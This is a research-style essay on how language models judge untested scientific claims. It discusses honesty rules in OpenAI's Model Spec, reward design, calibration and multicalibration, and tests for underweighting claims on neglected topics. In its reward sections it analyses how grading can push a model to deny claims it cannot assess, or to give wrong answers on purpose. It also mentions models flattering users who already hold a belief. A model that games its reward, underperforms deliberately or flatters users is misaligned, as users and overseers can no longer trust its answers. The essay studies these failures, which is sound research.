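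Many models can admit ignorance of recent events when told to. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. It estimated when each model's knowledge ended from the dates at which its accuracy dropped. GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after that point, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and the smallest Gemma 3 model tested declined 13%. Ordinary users seldom give such an instruction, so the models may admit ignorance less often in normal use.

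A model can also mislead without denying a claim, by relying on out-of-date information. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a given level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's training data appear to end. The model relied on older, less protective US standards without warning that they might be out of date.

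### What a search cannot find

Search could correct the answer about Maduro because many journalists had reported the capture. Searching makes a published result more likely to reach the model, but it can't find a study that nobody did, so it leaves coverage unchanged. According to the coverage formula, a fruitless search should sharply lower the probability of a claim on a well-studied topic but barely change it on a neglected one. A model that draws the same conclusion from every fruitless search will underweight claims on neglected topics, however well it searches.

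Searching for longer may help a little. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that could search Wikipedia repeatedly and choose what to read. Of 238 new claims for which "not enough information" was the correct answer, the agent got 90 right, compared with 67 for a system that searched once. But the agent did worse on the remaining claims, so it was no more accurate overall, and it used about nine model calls per claim instead of one.

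A search can also find a statement that the research has not been done. For example, a model that finds the January 2026 paper describing the toxicity of chloronitramide as unknown can correctly answer that nobody has settled the question. Like the "missing line" markers in the poems, such a statement gives the model text to attend to where there would otherwise be a gap. But people can only write such statements about gaps they have noticed. To discover any other gap, a model has to work out which studies ought to exist and look for each of them.

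## What honesty rules and training rewards do to untested claims

When a search finds no study of a claim, a model still has to answer. Developers influence its answer through written rules about honesty and post-training rewards.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec, and acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its released models do not yet fully follow them (OpenAI, 2025).

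On factual questions, OpenAI tells its models to use reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". When there are several views, the models should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works well when researchers have studied every view about equally. But in the earlier obesity example, a sponsor's spending produced four positive findings about inactivity for every one about soft drinks, although the two causes were equally important. A model that divided its attention in the same proportion would follow the instruction and pass on the sponsor's choice of topic.

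The rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. The fact that nobody has tested a claim often counts as such information, so a model that has it and writes only "there is no evidence" arguably breaks the rule. Yet OpenAI also accepts answers saying that some theories or practices "have no supporting factual evidence", which could describe either a treatment that failed in trials or one that nobody has tested.

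OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially if a wrong answer could cause serious harm. It lists five causes of uncertainty:

- limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning
- out-of-date information
- doubt about what the user wants
- limits inherent in the world, as with private information or historical counterfactuals
- predictions about the future

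An untested claim does not fit neatly into this list. The first item concerns what the model doesn't know, and the fourth concerns questions that have no definitive answer. Toxicologists can find out whether chloronitramide is harmful, but they had not done so by early 2026. A model could treat the claim as a gap in its own knowledge and answer "I don't know", but the user might then assume someone else knows the answer.

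OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". False premises and unsupported ones are different problems. Someone who asks which filter to buy "because chloronitramide causes cancer" is relying on an unsupported premise, and correcting it as false would imply knowledge that nobody has.

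In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the rules for its models, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar" (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

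In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives less weight to official positions and wants Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated even when this conflicts with the views of scientific or government bodies. Claude is therefore freer to take an unstudied risk seriously, but it may also be wrong more often when the official body is right.

### One claim under these rules

Suppose a user asks whether drinking chloronitramide for years is harmful, and the right probability is 20%, as in the invented example at the start. The October 2025 rules support a good answer, which is that toxicologists have not settled the question and that the compound resembles some known to be toxic. The possible harm is serious, so the model should make its uncertainty clear.

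But OpenAI also tells models not to express uncertainty in percentages unless asked. It suggests phrases such as "I think" and "it might be", which leave the user unable to tell whether the risk is 2% or 20%. The instruction to express uncertainty is also only a guideline, which context can override. If a company instructs the model to keep answers short and confident, the model could drop the caveat altogether.

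OpenAI ranks possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone does not determine what a model should do about chloronitramide, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points:

| Answer | Average if a confident error earns 0 | Average if a confident error earns −10 |
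|---|---|---|
| "It is harmless" | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| "It is probably harmless" | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With equal steps, the flat denial has the best average despite a 20% chance of being wrong. The hedged answer is best only when the penalty for a confident error is large enough. OpenAI adds that the ranking does not mean models should avoid expressing uncertainty, but does not specify the size of the steps.

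The answer "This has not been tested" has no obvious place in the ranking. A grader who thinks the question is about the state of the evidence would count it as a confident right answer, while one who wants a yes or no would count it as no answer.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Under the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true, answering "true" scores 0.3 points on average, "false" scores 0.7, and "nobody has tested this" scores 0. A model trained on this reward should learn to answer "false" whenever it assigns a claim a probability below 50%, even if its internal probabilities are exactly right. It should also answer "true" whenever the probability is above 50%, but few untested claims about a specific harm or cure start out that likely.

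Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is three points at a threshold of 75%. Calling the claim with a 30% chance of being true false then earns 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2 points on average, so "I don't know" scores better. If the claim had only a 10% chance of being true, calling it false would earn 0.6 points on average and would still score better than "I don't know". The rule therefore prevents unjustified denials only when the model is less sure than the threshold requires.

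All of this assumes that the grader has the right answer, which nobody has for an untested claim. The training questions may omit such claims, in which case the model applies habits it learned on settled ones. Or someone may have marked the claim "false" in the answer key because no study supports it. The reward would then directly teach the model to treat a lack of evidence as disproof.

### Rewarding the true probability

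A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes the reason to exaggerate. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, stating 30% has an expected score of 0.21, as in the earlier example, while stating 5% has a worse one, 0.2725. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the claim's uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for misstating the probability. Here the penalty is 0.25², or 0.0625. Stating 55% would incur the same penalty, so the rule discourages too much belief as strongly as too much doubt.

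The penalty becomes very small for unlikely claims. The penalty for stating 1% when the right figure is 5% is only 0.0016, so training would do little to correct that error. Yet a fivefold difference in the risk of a drinking-water contaminant could change a regulator's decision.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of score with ordinary grading. Their model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and its confidence in it. It earns one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. They compared this with training the same 7-billion-parameter model on right-or-wrong rewards alone.

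One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. The researchers removed one or both passages from some questions, so the model had to judge how much it could infer without them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points with the right-or-wrong reward and 3 with the combined reward, while accuracy was about the same. On mathematics problems, the gap was 26 points with the right-or-wrong reward and 10 with the combined one. The combined reward also improved calibration on kinds of questions not in the training data, while the right-or-wrong reward made it worse.

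The HotpotQA result is encouraging because the removed passages resemble missing studies. But every question still had a known answer, so the model could learn from feedback how often it was right when a passage was missing. Nobody can give it that feedback on unsettled claims.

Damani and colleagues prove that their combination encourages both accuracy and honest confidence if the penalty for misplaced confidence has an upper limit. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no such limit. If they had used it, the model could have done better by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 points on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong would earn zero if the model gave it 0% confidence.

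Even the combined reward does not stop a model from answering "no" to an untested claim. If the claim is 30% likely, "yes, with 30% confidence" earns an average of 0.3 − 0.21, or 0.09 points, while "no, with 70% confidence" earns 0.7 − 0.21, or 0.49. The second answer is honest if the user sees the confidence figure, but an app that displays only the answer would show a plain "no". Developers can avoid this by asking the model for the probability that the claim is true, as Igoe and colleagues did when they trained Ibis0.

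A proper scoring rule rewards a model for accurately predicting the answer key, even when the key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 untested claims are true, but the key marks all 100 as false because none has support. A model then scores best by giving each claim a probability of 0%, so the reward will train it to underestimate how likely such claims are to be true.

### Pressures from outside the training run

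Audits can push models towards firm denial. Tiller and colleagues (2026) put health questions to chatbots in February 2025, graded the answers against medical consensus, and judged about half of them problematic. A developer that wanted to do better on such an audit would train its chatbot to reject unsupported claims firmly. This makes the chatbot more accurate about claims that trials have refuted. But when nobody has tested a claim, the consensus may be only that there is no reason to believe it yet, and a firm "no" goes beyond that consensus.

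The way models summarise research can also favour whatever scientists have studied. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries counted as overgeneralised if, for example, they said a treatment "is effective" when the paper reported that it "was effective" in its participants. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in summaries written by people, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

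Overgeneralising a finding can make a model too doubtful of another claim. Suppose researchers have tested a drug only in men under 60, but the summary of their paper is simply that the drug is safe. A model that later relied on the summary would have reason to doubt that the drug harms women over 70, although nobody has studied that question and the paper itself gave no evidence either way.

Other pressures favour untested claims. A user convinced that a supplement works may prefer a chatbot that agrees. OpenAI's rules forbid such flattery and require the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A model that broke this rule would overrate an untested claim when talking to a believer and underrate it when talking to a sceptic.

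Changes to a chatbot's style can also improve or worsen how it describes untested claims. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting caveats could remove the statement that nobody has tested a claim, while less declarative phrasing could replace "this is false" with something more accurate.

### The case for strict evidence standards

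Most unsupported health claims in circulation are false. Anyone can make up a cure, and sellers choose claims that attract customers, whether or not they are plausible. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 such claims are true. A model that called them all false would be right 98% of the time. A model that gave each claim a 2% chance of being true would not be underweighting them, because 2% is the correct base rate.

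The harm that errors can cause is another reason to be strict about claimed cures. A patient who delays cancer treatment to try an untested diet may die, while one who ignores one of the 20 true claims usually still has conventional treatment. If a chatbot described every untested remedy as an open question, sellers could also quote it in their advertisements.

These are good reasons to assign low probabilities to claims of this kind, but not to every claim that lacks a supporting study. Chemists suspect chloronitramide because it resembles known toxic compounds, and nobody profits from selling the suspicion. If 20% of similar compounds are harmful, a model that assigned 2% because the claim is "unsupported" would be using the base rate for internet cures. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since dismissing a real hazard leaves people exposed to it. Altman and Bland made a similar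 distinction between adopting treatments and responding to threats to public health.

A model can also reject a claim as unproven without calling it false. If someone asks about a diet claimed to cure cancer, the model could reply that nobody has tested it, that very few such cures work when researchers test them, and that the patient should not give up treatment for it. This advice is as firm as "it doesn't work", and it remains correct if a later trial finds that the diet works.

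The word "unproven" on its own is a weaker reply. Some users will take it as encouragement, just as others take "no evidence" to mean "false". Adding how often similar claims turn out to be true helps with both misunderstandings, but the model must choose the right group of claims for the comparison.

### Has anyone measured what the rules do?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Comparing models' scores would not show the effect of any one rule, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data. An overall score also would not show how a model handled untested claims.

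*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 2,360 prompts based on the developers' written rules. In the main analysis, a model from the same developer graded each answer. This is a reasonable way to check whether a developer's models are consistent with one another, but a grader that treats "untested" as "false" would probably approve answers that do the same.

Neither evaluation isolates the effect of an honesty norm on neglected topics. The experiment by Damani and colleagues doesn't either, since it changed the reward and not a written rule. Researchers could isolate the effect by taking two copies of the same base model, teaching the norm to only one, and otherwise training them the same way. They would then ask both about claims that were untested when the training data ended but have since been settled, along with a matched set of well-studied claims.

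The researchers would need to record the model's probabilities as well as its wording. If the norm made a model write "this has not been tested" more often but left its probability at 5% for a claim with a 30% chance of being true, its answers would look more honest, but the model would still underweight the claim. Repeating the experiment with both kinds of reward would show whether right-or-wrong grading cancels out what the norm teaches.

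## Why calibration scores can miss neglected topics

Developers usually check a model's probabilities with a calibration score averaged over many questions, and a good average can hide a large error on some of them. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 scientific claims a 40% chance of being true, and later studies show that 400 are true. On average, the model is perfectly calibrated. But the claims might divide like this (the numbers are invented):

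| Topics | Claims | True | Share true | Error in the stated 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied | 900 | 342 | 38% | 2 points too high |
| Neglected | 100 | 58 | 58% | 18 points too low |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | None |

A probability of 40% implies that 360 of the 900 claims on well-studied topics are true, but only 342 were. It implies 40 true claims out of 100 on neglected topics, but 58 were true. The errors cancel when the topics are combined, because 400 of the 1,000 claims were true, which is exactly 40%. The gap of 18 on the neglected topics is almost four times the standard error for 100 claims, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This kind of error could occur if a model's probabilities didn't account for differences in coverage between topics.

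Opposite errors add up in the Brier score instead of cancelling, but the model's errors here barely raise it. The model scores 0.240, while one that answered 38% and 58% would score 0.236. The difference is small because the neglected claims are only a tenth of the total and most of the score comes from uncertainty that neither model could remove.

Averages hide errors in real tests too. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) reports corrections to the confidence of four open models, now old, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Two standard corrections that didn't take the subject into account did about equally well overall, with Brier scores of 0.230 and 0.228. But in medicine, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 23 percentage points after one correction and about 8 after the other.

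Errors can also cancel within a subject. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a small open model's answers about computer security. For answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% after a correction for each subject, average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% when it had not.

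Most such studies measure a model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't show whether the model gives claims too little or too much credence. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 points, whether it answers "false" or "true". But it underestimates how likely the claims are to be true if it answers "false", and overestimates this if it answers "true".

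### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent unfair predictions about people. A lender, for instance, could predict the same low chance of repaying a mortgage for everyone in a poor community. That prediction might be right on average, but it would hurt the members who were likely to repay.

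The groups can overlap, so one claim could belong to toxicology, to neglected topics and to claims of harm. A simple version of the algorithm starts with a model's probabilities for a set of claims whose outcomes are known:

1. Round the probabilities to a fixed set of values, such as whole percentages.
2. For each group and each value, compare the stated probability with the share of claims that were true.
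3. Find the largest error, measured as the squared gap multiplied by the number of claims.
4. Change the probability of those claims to the share that were true.
5. Repeat until every error is within a chosen tolerance.

In the example, the squared gap times the number of claims is 3.24 for the neglected topics and 0.36 for the others. The algorithm therefore first raises the probabilities for claims on neglected topics to 58%, then lowers the rest to 38%. If groups overlap, it may need many rounds, because correcting one group can miscalibrate another. Apart from small rounding effects, each correction lowers the Brier score, so the process eventually stops.

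If the tolerance is loose, a small group's errors can go uncorrected. In Detommaso and colleagues' version, the permitted squared error grows as the group shrinks. At a tolerance of 0.01, a group with a tenth of the claims may be off by almost 32 points, so the algorithm would leave the neglected claims at 40%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold every group to the same tolerance, but their method then needs far more data for small groups. Their proof requires about 32 times as many known outcomes if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population instead of 10%.

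An evaluator can also report the worst group's error, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. In the example, that would be 18 points. This measure is less useful when groups are tiny. With 50 groups of 20 claims each, chance alone would probably put at least one group off by 25 points or more.

Someone also has to choose which groups to check. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) warns that multicalibration may overlook any group that nobody identified in advance, and proposes finding groups that the model has learned implicitly. Researchers can search for hidden errors automatically, but they still need known outcomes to recognise them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), for example, uses exam questions with answer keys.

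The lack of outcomes is the harder problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may mean little in a community where a lender has made few loans, because there are too few records to learn from. Neglected topics have the same problem, since few studies have settled any claims about them.

### Which questions have answers

Researchers score calibration against known answers, so they choose questions that have already been settled. Müller and colleagues used questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics because software could check the answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested 11 models on four sets of questions, including trivia and basic science. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) covers medicine, but it uses questions from entrance exams, and examiners have no reason to include questions that medicine hasn't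 answered.

One of Xia and colleagues' sets, PopQA, includes many obscure subjects, but even there every answer is already on record.

Researchers also choose questions by difficulty. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a program on 20 sets of questions to estimate the probability that a model's answer is right. The paper favours sets on which strong models answer 20% to 80% correctly, because the program needs examples of both success and failure. It also counts a refusal to answer as an error, so a model that declined to answer because nobody had tested a claim would lose credit.

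Some tests include questions without answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses a set with 1,032 of them. Such questions can show whether a model answers "I don't know", but not whether a probability of 5% is too low, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

Forecasting tests avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet, but their questions are also unevenly spread across topics. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count of 6,402 questions from the ForecastBench test. More than half concern security and defence, and fewer than 5% concern health care and biology.

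The choice of subjects would matter less if good calibration carried over from one subject to another. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that calibration stayed stable as questions became more specialised, though accuracy fell. But its measure depends on how a model ranks its answers by confidence, and lowering every probability on a topic by 18 points would leave the ranking unchanged.

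Tests that consider the size of the probabilities are less encouraging. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses questions from one subject to build sets of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time, then tries the method on another subject. Across 17 subjects, the sets for several models fell short of 90% for at least half of the subject pairs. *OpenEstimate* (2025) finds that models' stated uncertainty was a good guide to their accuracy on data from a US health survey, but not necessarily on data about jobs or private companies.

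### A test that could decide the question

Researchers could test for underweighting directly with claims that were first tested after a model's training data ended. They would pair each claim from a neglected topic with one of the same kind from a well-funded topic. For example, they could pair the claim that a little-studied water contaminant causes cancer with the same claim about a new compound from a heavily studied family.

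The researchers would ask the model for the probability of each claim, with web search turned off, and compare the averages with the outcomes. These invented results show what they might learn:

| Neglected topics: stated, true | Well-funded topics: stated, true | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 35% | 20%, 21% | The model underweights claims on neglected topics |
| 20%, 35% | 20%, 35% | It underweights untested claims in general |
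| 20%, 12% | 20%, 21% | It is too ready to believe claims on neglected topics |

Comparing the two groups' Brier scores could be misleading because the score also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The group with fewer true claims could score better even if the model judged its claims less well.

The test would need about 380 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them, and it may be hard to find that many newly settled claims on neglected topics.

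Parts of this design already exist. *SciPredict* (2026) asks models to predict the results of experiments published after March 2025, and reports severe calibration failures. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) divides 500 questions by whether each one's source paper appeared before or after a model's training data ended. On yes-or-no questions about later papers, a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.57 without web search and 0.67 with it. With a date cutoff on the search, it scored 0.58, so most of the gain probably came from finding the published results. To test for underweighting, researchers would also have to sort claims like these by how much funding their topics receive.

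Turning off search does not prevent every leak. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o whose answers showed no knowledge of events after October 2023. When they wrote in the prompt that its knowledge cutoff was in November, it gave the date of a meeting that month between the US and Chinese presidents, although it could have inferred the date from earlier reports. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only results published after the model's release.

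The choice of claims can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a question someone might have written in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the test includes only settled questions, the answer must be no. Similarly, if a ten-year drug trial that began in 2020 has already produced an answer, it must have ended early, perhaps because the drug was clearly working or clearly harmful. Researchers should include a claim only if either answer could have emerged by now.

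Researchers should also avoid collecting claims from published papers, since journals favour positive results. They could instead use trial registries and grant records, which list studies before their results are known. Better still, they could record a model's probabilities today for claims that registered studies are about to test, then wait for the results. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for testing forecasters, though it can take months or years.

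Even then, the later studies may be too weak to settle the claims. Suppose that 30% of the claims are true and the model correctly gives each one a 30% chance. If the studies detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of the false claims, 27.5% of the claims will appear true. If the studies are small and detect only 40% of real effects, only 15.5% will appear true, and the model will seem to overrate the claims. Neglected topics may well attract smaller studies, so this error could hide underweighting. Researchers could count only large studies, or ask the model how likely a particular study is to report an effect.

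### Claims that win funding are not typical

The test's main weakness is that it covers only claims somebody chose to study. Chloronitramide, for example, drew attention partly because it resembles known toxic compounds, and researchers might take much longer to test a byproduct without that warning sign.

Suppose there are 1,000 untested claims on neglected topics, of which 200 are true, and a model gives each claim a 20% chance of being true. Funders then pay for studies of 20% of the true claims and 7.5% of the false ones, because they can partly tell which are promising. The studies cover 40 true claims and 60 false ones, so 40% of the tested claims are true. Scored on those claims alone, the model appears to underestimate neglected claims by 20 percentage points, although its average for all 1,000 was right.

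Whether this counts against the model depends on what the funders knew. If they relied on published clues that were in the model's training data, a better model would have given the promising claims a probability above 20%. If they relied on an unpublished pilot study, the model could not have done so.

The matched claims from well-funded topics help because funders choose among those too. If funders were equally selective in both groups, the effect of their selectivity on the comparison would largely cancel out. But they may be more selective on neglected topics, where money is scarcer, and the test would then exaggerate the model's bias.

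The surest solution is to pick neglected claims at random and fund studies of them. This is feasible where machines can test thousands of combinations cheaply, as in the experiments behind EDB-Bio, but expensive for a claim about the effects of drinking tap water for decades.

Some claims are tested for reasons largely unrelated to their plausibility. The European Union's REACH law, for example, sets data requirements by tonnage, whether or not anyone suspects harm. Researchers could record a model's estimates of the probability that chemicals approaching the 1,000-tonne threshold are harmful. The sample would not be perfectly random, since a company might keep production of a suspect chemical below the threshold, and the data would come from the companies themselves.

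### Possible remedies

If developers had the outcomes, they could adjust a model's probabilities for each group, as multicalibration does. Without the outcomes, they would have to reuse a correction from better-studied topics, and the experiment with 17 subjects suggests that such corrections often fail.

A correction can also improve a calibration score while making the probabilities less informative. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had models rate texts on 14 qualities, such as politeness. Standard corrections often reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from over 40 points to under 3, but most did so partly by moving nearly every confidence figure close to the average. On a neglected topic, such a correction could give a likely hazard and a far-fetched cure almost the same probability.

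A correction based on how a model reasons may carry over better to neglected topics. Fedorova and colleagues had another model record features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, and corrected confidence using those features alone. On all four of their question sets, this method improved calibration within subjects more than a single overall correction did, even though it did not use the subjects. If the same features accompany errors on neglected topics, developers could correct some of those errors without any outcomes from those topics. The four sets contain only settled questions, so they cannot show whether this would work.

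Another remedy is for the model to state how much a topic has been studied when it gives a probability. It could say that a compound has about a 20% chance of causing harm, judging by similar compounds, but that no study has tested it. This would tell the reader how little evidence there was, though it would not correct a bad probability.

Models may not write such statements well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how accurately models put risks into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for conveying how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying how uncertain an estimate was. A separate program could instead add the number of studies from a database. The number would still need interpreting, because ten small trials may provide less evidence than one large one.

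Developers could also attach funding data to the documents that a model learns from or finds in a search. This would help a model judge sponsored results. Igoe and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how conflicts of interest affect a model's judgment. But funding data would not reveal undisclosed funding or studies that were never run.

Funding totals for whole topics might help more. Developers could compare research spending on each health problem with the harm that problem causes, as researchers have done for gun violence, and give the model the result. The same comparison would identify neglected topics for multicalibration, but developers would still need studies to supply the outcomes.
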